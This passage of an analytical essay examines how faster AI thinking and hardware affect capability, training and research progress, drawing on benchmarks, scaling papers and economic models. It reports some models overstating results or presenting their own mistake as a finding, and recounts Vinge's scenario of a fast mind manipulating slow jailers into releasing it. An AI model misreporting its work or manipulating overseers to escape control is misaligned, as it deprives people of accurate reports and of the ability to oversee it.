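DeepMind tested a later version of AlphaStar under tighter limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) reports that this version could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute, and had to look at the game through a camera view like a human player's. It still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official European server. AlphaStar evidently had more than fast reactions, though the limits left it some mechanical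 advantages, since a program does not tire or miss its target as people do.

Today's general-purpose models are often at a disadvantage in speed. Tang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on real-time tasks, most of which it completed only when they stopped the clock. A faster service could have let the model use more of its ability.

Vinge imagined a much greater difference in speed, between a person locked in a house and jailers who think a million times more slowly and have only limited contact with the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that over some years of thinking, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would lead the jailers to set the prisoner free. Ten of the prisoner's years would last about five minutes for the jailers. But the prisoner could learn about the jailers only as quickly as they acted and replied, so much of the planning would rest on very little evidence. Hutter's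 point about a fast mind running short of information applies here.

### From a faster mind to a smarter one

Bostrom argues that speed, collective and quality superintelligence could each in time invent the technology to create the other two. He therefore thinks all three could indirectly achieve the same things, but that a mind of higher quality could directly solve some problems that are practically out of reach for the others.

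Even if its brain ran much faster, a dog could not study that brain, write down what it learned or follow instructions for building a better one. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any step-by-step procedure, even one somebody else invented, given enough time and paper. A human-level machine running fast could therefore work through designs too complicated to hold in mind at once, but it would still have to find a good design and recognise it as good.

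Extra speed doesn't help when a method cannot represent the answer. Suppose a program has to turn on a lamp when exactly one of two switches is on. It gives each switch a number, adds the numbers of the switches that are on, and lights the lamp if the total reaches a threshold. The threshold must be above zero, or the lamp would come on with both switches off. Each number must reach the threshold by itself, so their sum does too, and the lamp wrongly comes on when both switches are on. Running the program faster only lets it try more pairs of numbers, none of which can work. A programmer could solve the problem by adding one intermediate step that detects when both switches are on.

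Other methods could find the answer in principle but would take far too long. A program that tries every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ to check. If it could handle 40 choices in the time available, a millionfold speed-up would let it handle 60, because 20 more choices multiply the work by about a million. Walsh argues that, for AI in general, even exponential improvements in performance cannot keep up with some problems, but concedes that much of AI gets round such problems with rules of thumb that work well enough in practice.

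Bostrom's claim is therefore most plausible for a fast mind that already does research about as well as people do, because it could change its methods when they failed, as human researchers do. If a mind could not tell a promising direction from a poor one, extra speed would mainly lead it to the wrong results sooner.

### Fast work without good judgement

Models in late 2026 still had this weakness in some kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that employees do at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. On average, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

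A model that writes a report in minutes, where a person would take hours, could spend the time saved on a second draft or another experiment. The models in these tests made little use of that time. More revision might not have helped, because Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that cannot tell which of two drafts is better may make a good draft worse by revising it.

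*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person could have found the mistake by asking why the answers were empty, without working unusually fast.

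Models have also had trouble finding new methods, even with a generous budget for experiments. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

AI models' judgement varies with the task and is improving. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading researcher, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The paper also cites a broader, more favourable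 analysis. By that analysis's measure, AI's ability to direct its own research had doubled every three months since December 2025 and already exceeded that of human experts.

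## What hardware speed does for learning

A language model gains most of its abilities in training, when a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of text. Fast hardware can train a model on more text in a month than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Most of that advantage comes from parallel work, which can shorten training only up to a point and helps less when a model learns by attempting long tasks.

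### The reading time of a training corpus

Trinity Large is a model with 400 billion weights from the American company Arcee AI. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) trained it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs, as they report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. A person reading nonstop at the average speed of about 5.3 tokens per second would need about 100,000 years to read that much. The training run took 33 days, according to VentureBeat, so the GPUs processed the text about 1.1 million times as fast as a person could read it.

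The GPUs processed about 15,000 passages every 20 seconds on average. Each passage was 8,192 tokens long, which a person would take 26 minutes to read. The GPUs were therefore about 75 times as fast as a person on a single passage, and they processed 15,000 passages in the same time. Even the factor of 75 comes partly from parallel work, because a model in training can process all the tokens of a passage together, as it does with a prompt.

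Copies of a model can combine what they learn. Each group of GPUs computes how the weights should change to better predict its own share of the text, and the system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of sharing among the advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. Fifteen thousand people could read 15,000 passages at once, but each would know only one of them until they shared what they had learned through speech, writing or demonstration, which is much slower.

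Faster chips also helped. Arcee AI had budgeted for just over 30 days on its GPUs. Arcee's Lucas Atkins told VentureBeat that the same training run would probably have taken two to three months on the previous generation of Nvidia chips.

### Training as a chain of updates

In each training update, the system runs a batch of text forward through the model's layers and measures how wrong the predictions were. It then works backward through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and changes all the weights slightly to reduce it. The next batch can't start until the weights have changed, so a run of *K* updates that each take *t* seconds lasts *K* × *t* seconds.

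Trinity Large trained on batches of about 101 million tokens for the first 4.9 trillion tokens and 134 million after that. At one update per batch, it made about 139,000 updates, or one every 20 seconds. By this measure it learned more slowly than a person, who can learn from touching a hot stove in much less than 20 seconds. But each of the larger batches held as much text as a person could read in nearly ten months without stopping.

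A company with more GPUs can divide each batch among more of them, which shortens each update. It can also use larger batches, so the model needs fewer updates.

### The critical batch size

A batch gives an estimate of how the weights should change, much as an opinion poll gives one of how people will vote. A larger poll is more accurate, but once the leader is clear, asking more people adds little. The critical batch size is roughly the point beyond which larger batches only slightly reduce the number of updates needed.

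Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives the usual formula:

(*K*/*K*min − 1)(*D*/*D*min − 1) = 1

Here *K* is the number of updates and *D* the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given quality. *K*min is the fewest updates that can reach that quality, however large the batches, and *D*min is the fewest tokens that can reach it, however small the batches. The critical batch size is *D*min/*K*min. For a batch *r* times that size, the formula gives *K* = *K*min(1 + 1/*r*) and *D* = *D*min(1 + *r*).

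Suppose training needs at least 100,000 updates (*K*min), however large the batch. At the critical batch size, it takes 200,000 updates. A batch ten times larger cuts this to 110,000 but uses 5.5 times as many tokens. Once the number of updates reaches its minimum, the run can finish sooner only if each update takes less time, so serial speed sets the minimum training time.

The formula is only approximate. Schaipp points out that it implies an ideal batch size of one, which doesn't match what researchers find in practice. Schaipp's own formula treats too small a batch and too few updates as separate sources of error, so larger batches cannot make up for too few updates. When Schaipp fitted it to existing training runs, the best batch size grew as about the 0.57 power of the number of training tokens. Ten times as much text would then require batches 3.7 times as large and 2.7 times as many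 updates. Larger runs therefore need more updates, one after another, even at the best batch size.

The critical batch size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them allowed a model with a billion weights to reach a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) suggest in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that the critical batch size rises because a poor model's mistakes show up in almost any text, but as the model improves, it takes more examples to detect what is still wrong.

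### The latency limit on large runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimated how large a training run could get before latency made it impossible to finish in three months. In their simplified model, each update requires four matrix multiplications per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each must wait for the one before. They assume each multiplication takes 9 microseconds, including communication. With 100 layers, an update takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, no matter how many GPUs share the work.

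About 2.2 billion such updates fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model could train on about 9 quadrillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 training tokens per weight, so the largest possible model would have about 440 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations.

Existing runs are far from this limit. Trinity Large has 60 layers, so by the same formula each update would take at least 2.2 milliseconds and the whole run about five minutes. The real run took more than 9,000 times as long. For now, companies can shorten training by adding GPUs.

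Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected GPUs to become less efficient in training runs larger than about 10²⁸ operations, mostly because data could not move between and within the GPUs fast enough. That size is well below the latency limit but about 100 times the largest run of 2024. At the growth rate of the time, companies would reach it in about three years and the latency limit in about seven.

Batches have since grown far beyond the 4 million tokens in this forecast. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batches of up to 94.4 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 61 layers. The latency limit rises with the square of batch size divided by the number of layers, and falls for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figures put it at about 10³³ operations, roughly 50 times the original estimate.

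Better training methods may explain part of the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Trinity Large both used Muon, a newer method of updating weights, and Sirovatka and colleagues credit Muon with a larger critical batch size than the older standard method. A formula in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), derived from much smaller runs, would put the critical batch size for 17 trillion training tokens at about 38 million tokens. Trinity Large used batches of up to 134 million tokens. Either Muon raised the critical size considerably, or the run used its text less efficiently to finish sooner.

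Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed for larger batches, and in their most optimistic case the latency limit rises to 3 × 10³⁶ operations. A training run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. They estimated that even 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices. Money and energy therefore seem likely to limit training before latency does. Their forecast about efficiency is unresolved, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed only about 10²⁵ operations to train.

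### Simulated years of play

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, learned this way by playing against itself. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the system played about 180 years of games every day. In 2019 it beat the world champions.

At 180 years of play per day, the system gained experience about 66,000 times as fast as a person playing in real time. This speed came from running many games at once. OpenAI spread the work over 128,000 processor cores, and each core simulated only about half a day of play per day on average. The system also received points during a match, for example for earning gold, so it could learn before the match ended.

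### Learning from long tasks

AI agents often get a score only at the end of a task. If the task is to write a program, the tests may not work until the program is nearly complete. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the model generates a set of attempts, the system scores them and updates the weights, and the updated model generates the next set.

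This makes each update slower than in ordinary training. The model has to write each attempt token by token, stopping whenever it runs a program or waits for a result. Gholipour and colleagues found that generating attempts took 49% of the time for each update with shorter answers and 58% with longer ones. Earlier studies they cite found higher shares, from about 70% to more than 90%.

The slowest attempts cause much of the delay. A common method has the model try the same task several times and rewards the attempts that score above the group's average, so it needs every score before it can reward any of them. In an example from *Pacemaker* (2026), seven of eight attempts finished within 148 seconds and the last took 470. *Heddle* (2026) found that the longest attempt at a coding task took more than four times as long as the median. *WAR* (2026) notes that adding GPUs does not solve this,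 because many sit idle while the last few attempts finish.

*SortedRL* (2026) reports that a typical round of attempts takes 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. In *QwenGyre* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion weights on a larger task, building complete software projects from written descriptions. The model tried each project 16 times, and for 61.1% of the projects its longest attempt took at least four hours.

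The team made 48 updates in 75.4 hours, or one every 1.6 hours, about 280 times as long as Trinity Large needed per update. The updates raised the model's score on a software test from 52.5% to 58.5%. This kind of training can therefore achieve a lot with few updates, but each one takes a long time.

An update can take less time than a single attempt because the system may start new attempts before it finishes learning from the old ones, and it may make several updates from one round of attempts. Wang and colleagues saved further time by moving idle GPUs from generating attempts to updating the weights. Two systems with more conventional arrangements took 91.5 and 134.6 hours for the same number of updates. The drawback of overlapping attempts with updates is that the model learns partly from attempts by an earlier version of itself, which may be a poorer guide to what it should change now.

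Higher output speed would shorten the time the system spends writing each attempt, but not the time its programs take to run. Extra GPUs would mainly let it run more attempts in parallel.

### How much data people need

People learn from much less data than this, so part of the machines' speed only makes up for inefficient learning. Someone who read for 16 hours a day for 20 years would get through about 2.2 billion tokens, less than a seven-thousandth of Trinity Large's training text. Children learn a language from far less. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on about as much text as a child encounters, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13.

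OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 over ten months, while a person who practises eight hours a day for ten years plays for a little over three years in total.

These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the difference. Trinity Large's text covered many languages, programming and science, far more than any one person learns. Its developers also drew on a collection in which more than 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens were synthetic, and much of that synthetic text rephrased existing web pages. People learn from sight, touch and conversation as well as reading, and they start with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Nobody has a good way to measure all this in tokens, so the evidence shows a large gap in data efficiency but not its exact size.

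Extra computation can make up for some missing data. In the 2023 BabyLM competition, the best models trained on 100 million words went over the same text many times and outscored some models trained on trillions. But the competition mostly tested knowledge of language, and repetition cannot teach a model facts that its text does not contain.

In theory, computation should also be able to replace some data. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, an idealized mathematical learner that would learn from data more efficiently than any system anyone could build. No real computer could run AIXI, because it considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, but a faster computer could test more explanations against each observation.

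How well speed makes up for inefficient learning depends on how quickly new experience can be produced. OpenAI could simulate a year of Dota 2 in eight minutes because its computers could run the game's rules. Simulating a year of patients taking a new drug would require already knowing how their bodies will respond, so a learner that needs thousands of such cases has to wait for real patients, however fast its hardware is.

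## What faster thinking does for research

Much of research is thinking, and most discoveries build on earlier ones. A fast thinker might therefore complete a long series of discoveries sooner, which a larger staff could not do. Thinking faster does not shorten the waiting that research also involves, such as when a biologist waits for cells to grow or an AI engineer waits for a training run to finish.

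### Discoveries that wait for other discoveries

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that time is most of what separates the 21st century from the 11th. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity. Extra people help when they can make several discoveries at once, but not when each discovery depends on the one before. Yudkowsky calls the length of such a sequence "serial causal depth".

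Computers can carry out very long sequences of operations. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about 10¹² remarks. A processor from 2013 could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential operations in a day. Yudkowsky concedes that a single operation, such as a multiplication, is very simple, so the comparison doesn't show how many thoughts a computer could have in a day.

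Most laboratories close at night, which is some evidence that thinking time holds science back. Yudkowsky reasons that if instruments were the main limit, somebody would keep them running, as astronomers do with large telescopes. Researchers who didn't need sleep would speed up a typical laboratory.

This shows that many laboratories have some spare capacity, but not how much. If a laboratory's instruments are busy for eight hours a day, faster researchers could run at most three times as many experiments on them. After that, the laboratory would need more instruments. Some experiments, such as those that involve growing cells, also run overnight with nobody there, so an empty laboratory may still be in use.

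Yudkowsky also cites the chipmaker Intel, which could have hired twice as many researchers but did not, presumably because they would not have produced new chips twice as fast. A reader of Yudkowsky's draft noted that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

Science as a whole seems to gain little from extra people. Yudkowsky judges that it changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He admits he has only a distant grasp of most fields, but there are better figures for computer chips. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

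These poor returns have several possible explanations, and not all of them favour fast thinkers. If discoveries have to be made in sequence, a fast thinker gains a lot. If problems have become harder, a fast thinker also has to do more work for each advance. Yudkowsky thinks the most plausible explanation is that human institutions waste much of the extra effort. For example, a new theory may not be accepted until its opponents retire. If he is right, large numbers of machines might do much better than large numbers of people, even without thinking faster.

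Yudkowsky's last piece of evidence is a 1999 chess match that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. The team played far better than its best individual members would have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves.

Yudkowsky later added a correction saying that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game. He wrote that this weakens the evidence "substantially". Even without this problem, the match would be weak evidence about speed, because Kasparov won through skill rather than speed. It is better evidence that groups duplicate work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's summary, *New report*, noted that a new member of a team of 5,000 would mostly consider moves that others had already considered.

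### One fast researcher or a hundred ordinary ones

Suppose a research question takes ten steps, each of which takes a month of thought and depends on the result of the step before. An ordinary researcher needs ten months to answer it, while one who thinks 100 times as fast needs about three days. A hundred ordinary researchers still need ten months if they can't divide up a step, although they can answer 100 such questions in that time. The fast researcher can also answer 100 questions in ten months, and can use each answer to work on the next question.

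The lead shrinks if each step also needs a week-long experiment. The ordinary researcher then takes about 53 weeks and the fast one a little over ten, so thinking 100 times as fast produces the answer only about five times as fast. The fast researcher can work on other questions during the experiments, but needs enough equipment to run all the experiments at once.

A hundred researchers may also have a wider range of ideas. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Copies of an AI model currently lack this variety because they tend to have the same biases.

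Economists allow for duplicated work by assuming that the rate of progress grows as *L*^λ, where *L* is the amount of research effort and λ is at most 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call this a parallelization penalty. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. Making the existing team think 100 times as fast should avoid the penalty, because it amounts to giving the same people 100 times as long to think. Whitfill and Wu's model doesn't capture this difference because it counts AI researchers only by the number of copies a company can run.

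Trammell argues that even with the penalty, large teams look too productive, because enough researchers could still make progress at any speed. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers a field can use at once. Better tools raise that limit. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory changes at once, or software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

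AI researchers could work together in larger numbers than people can, because they can share notes, code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in that number. After that, adding more copies would help only as fast as the tools for coordinating them improved.

### Companies with slower researchers

Since nobody can speed up a company's researchers 50 times to see what happens, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, suggest imagining a slower company instead. They compare three AI companies that use the same total amount of computing, equal to running one Nvidia H100 chip for 10 million years, but have different amounts of time and different staff.

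| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Typical of a leading AI company | Mixed, including some of the best | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp stands for the same company after AI has taken over the research. Its 50 years represent one calendar year in which the researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore that a company with 50 years could also do very long training runs.

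Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If having fewer, slower researchers would reduce progress that much, having more, faster ones should increase it by a similar factor. AutomatedCorp should therefore make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a shorter version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

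Faster thinking may account for little of the factor of 20. Greenblatt assumes a λ of about 0.3 for very large teams, so having fifty times as many staff multiplies progress by about 3.2. If the factors multiply, better researchers and the fiftyfold gain in speed together contribute the remaining factor of about six. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in that fiftyfold gain, and better coordination accounts for some of the rest.

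The comparison also assumes that gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, which they may not be. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows far less wheat, but one with 100 times as much may grow hardly any more. AI companies have presumably chosen their mix of staff and chips to suit researchers who think at human speed. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-millionfold in about 12 years without becoming useless, so today's mix is unlikely to be special. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and could argue, wrongly, that faster researchers would hardly help.

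This is a good reason to doubt that faster thinking stops helping right at human speed, but it doesn't show that the next fiftyfold increase would help as much as the last.

### How waiting limits the gain

Amdahl's law, which gives the benefit of extra processors, also gives the benefit of faster thinking. Suppose a project takes a time *T* and the researchers spend a share *p* of it thinking. Thinking takes *pT* and everything else takes (1 − *p*)*T*. If thinking becomes *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes (1 − *p*)*T* + *pT*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

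speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking took no time, *p*/*s* would be zero and the speed-up would reach its limit of 1/(1 − *p*). The shares in this table are illustrations rather than measurements, and projects within each field vary widely.

| Kind of research | Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
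| Laboratory biology | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| AI experiments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Software | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 0.99 | 50 | 100 |

Mathematics gains the most from faster thinking because its researchers need little besides thought. But even if a mathematician spends only 1% of a project waiting, perhaps for a long calculation, the same wait takes up about half of the project once thinking is 100 times as fast.

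Programmers have to wait for tests to run and for users to report problems. In AI research, the main delay can be training runs, the largest of which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

Biologists may have to wait for cells, animals or patients, so beyond a certain point, thinking faster barely speeds up their research. If they spend a fifth of a project's time thinking, doubling their thinking speed makes the project 1.11 times as fast, and thinking instantly would make it only 1.25 times as fast.

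*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* ranks fields similarly. It predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. But if experiments were what held most sciences back, mathematics should already have advanced much faster than they have. Yudkowsky raises this possibility without settling it, and progress is hard to compare between fields as different as mathematics and drug development. If mathematics has advanced at about the same pace as other fields, the time researchers spend thinking may account for more of the delay in those fields than the table implies.

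*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to research budgets. In the strictest version of its model, no research task can make up for a shortage of another, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with shares of spending instead of time. If machines account for a third of spending and become infinitely productive, progress speeds up 1.5 times. In a looser version, where one task can partly make up for a shortage of another, the same change speeds up progress 2.25 times.

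Jones finds that much larger gains require machines to take over more of people's current work. In the looser version, infinitely productive machines that took over a quarter of people's current research tasks would speed up progress at most fourfold. If they took over nine tenths, the limit would be 225-fold. A company with fast but narrow AI might therefore gain more from teaching it new tasks than from making it faster.

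### Reorganising around scarce experiments

Amdahl's law gives the speedup for researchers who keep running the same experiments. If thinking is fast and experiments are scarce, a sensible laboratory would instead plan each experiment more carefully and study the results for longer.

A project with 20 experiments in a row, each lasting a week and preceded by a week of thought, takes 40 weeks. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes 20.2 weeks, a speed-up of 2.0. If better planning also makes half the experiments unnecessary, with the same total amount of thought, the project takes 10.2 weeks, a speed-up of 3.9. If the laboratory can instead run all 20 experiments five at a time, the project takes 4.2 weeks, a speed-up of 9.5.

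Experiments run in the same batch can't use each other's results. Batching also helps with some delays more than others. A biologist waiting for cells to grow can fill more dishes, since five take no longer than one. An AI company whose chips are all busy can benefit from better planning, but it gains nothing by starting five training runs at once, because each run gets a fifth of the chips and takes about five times as long.

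Laboratories could also buy faster instruments. Yudkowsky notes that there has been little reason to develop them while human thought was the slowest part of research. Once machines did the thinking, money would go towards removing whatever slowed them down. New instruments take time to build, though, and Yudkowsky accepts that fast thinkers could wait a long time for them, by their own standards. He pictures the fast thinkers as a civilisation in a box with slow internet access, which would study every piece of data it had while it looked for quicker ways to act on the world.

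Training runs may also become less of an obstacle. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving an existing model instead of starting again, or find methods that reach the same ability with less training. They say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### How much computing power thought can replace

Economists have tried harder to measure the trade-off between thought and experiments in AI research than in any other field. They describe it with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra thought can make up for any shortage of computing power for experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits progress, however much thought a company adds. At zero, extra thought is useless without more computing power.

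Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. During those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

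Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than computing power itself. Those runs grew so quickly that each large experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

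The gap between the two estimates matters enormously. Suppose a company does 100 times as much thinking with the same chips, and thought and computing carry equal weight at the start. The standard formula, which leaves out the parallelization penalty, then gives these increases in useful research effort:

| Basis of the estimate | Elasticity | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, total research computing | 2.58 | 35 times |
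| Workers and machinery in US manufacturing | 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, number of large experiments | about 0 | none |

The manufacturing figure comes from an Epoch AI argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used this figure as a guide. It is a weak guide because training a model has little in common with running a factory.

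Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took pay figures partly from job advertisements and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That ratio came from a report about OpenAI in 2024. If it changed over time, their estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong.

With an elasticity of zero, extra thought adds nothing, yet Amdahl's law gave a twofold speed-up for a project that was half thought. The results differ because Amdahl's law assumes that experiments stop while people think, so faster thinkers gain by leaving equipment idle for less time. A large AI company has many researchers with experiments waiting to run, so its chips may already be busy day and night. Faster thinking could then help only by making the experiments better.

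The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two models depends largely on what researchers can learn from small experiments. In a discussion below Greenblatt and Lifland's post, one participant suggested that a company could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to its size. The final model would use perhaps a thousandth of the training computation, a loss the participant equated to a little over four years of progress in algorithms. Another commenter found this plausible, but doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could have led to reasoning models. Models that small might have been too weak to show whether the idea worked.

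Papers from 2026 leave the question open. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and note that researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck and note that progress in algorithms has so far depended on growing computing power. They ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI workers.

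### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematics should be where machines gain most from fast thinking, and in September 2026 it produced a striking example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

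The agents worked a combined 880,000 hours, which would take a single agent 100 years, but no chain of reasoning in the project can have lasted longer than 88 hours. An agent writing 50 tokens per second for all 88 hours would have produced about 16 million tokens, roughly as many as a person could speak in 30 working weeks. By this rough measure, speed allowed each agent to fit some months of human thought into about four days, and running 10,000 agents multiplied the total by 10,000.

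How much it helped to use many agents depends on how often they repeated one another's work. If they never did, one agent would have needed the full 100 years. If λ was 0.5, one agent would have needed only 100 times as long as the group, or about a year. OpenAI could measure the effect by giving smaller groups a similar problem.

The problem suited a large number of agents because they could try different approaches at once without sharing scarce equipment, and a computer could check the finished proof. Genewein and colleagues include this proof among the results that AI can still achieve only at high cost.

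The agents also needed enough skill to recognise and develop a promising approach. How much of that approach was their own is disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the case shows how quickly many agents can carry out a good idea, but is weaker evidence that they can find one.

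### An attempt to invent a training method

In Owen and Bye's October 2026 trial at Epoch AI, models had to find such an idea in AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best attempt, achieving 15% of the human training method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

A faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached the same 15% sooner. It might have done better by using the extra time to try more ideas, but it would still have had to run an experiment for each one. Neither model came close, and one did several times as well as the other, which suggests that skill mattered. Models that overstate their results are also poor judges of which idea to pursue next, and thinking faster would not fix that.

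Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method but had trouble making it work. The trial did not use thousands of agents, so it leaves open whether a large group would have succeeded.

These cases differ in the field, the models, the number of agents and the effort needed to check an answer, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of speed. Trammell proposes a cleaner experiment, in which progressively larger groups of AI agents try to make the training of a small language model more efficient within a fixed time. Researchers could see when additional agents began to repeat one another's work. If they also ran the same agents at several output speeds, with the same budget for experiments, they could measure the effect of faster thinking.

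## Whether speed is a one-off gain or a lasting driver

Machines that speed up research could use some of that research to make themselves faster. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether each gain in speed makes the next one arrive sooner.

### The speed explosion

The simplest argument for acceleration assumes that computers double in speed every two years and that these doublings are the work of human designers, who think at a fixed speed. Suppose machines as able as people take over the design work, and each doubling still takes two years of their thinking time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Chalmers quotes this argument from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky and calls the result a speed explosion.

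After *n* doublings, 4(1 − 1/2^*n*) years have passed, so even an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. The tenth would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth two minutes. Chalmers adds that if each generation of machines were also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within those four years. He does not expect this to happen literally, because the laws of physics limit how fast any machine can run, but he thinks the argument gives some reason to expect machines to approach those limits.

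Chalmers credits the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. But Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, relied on cheaper machines, not faster ones. His model has two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

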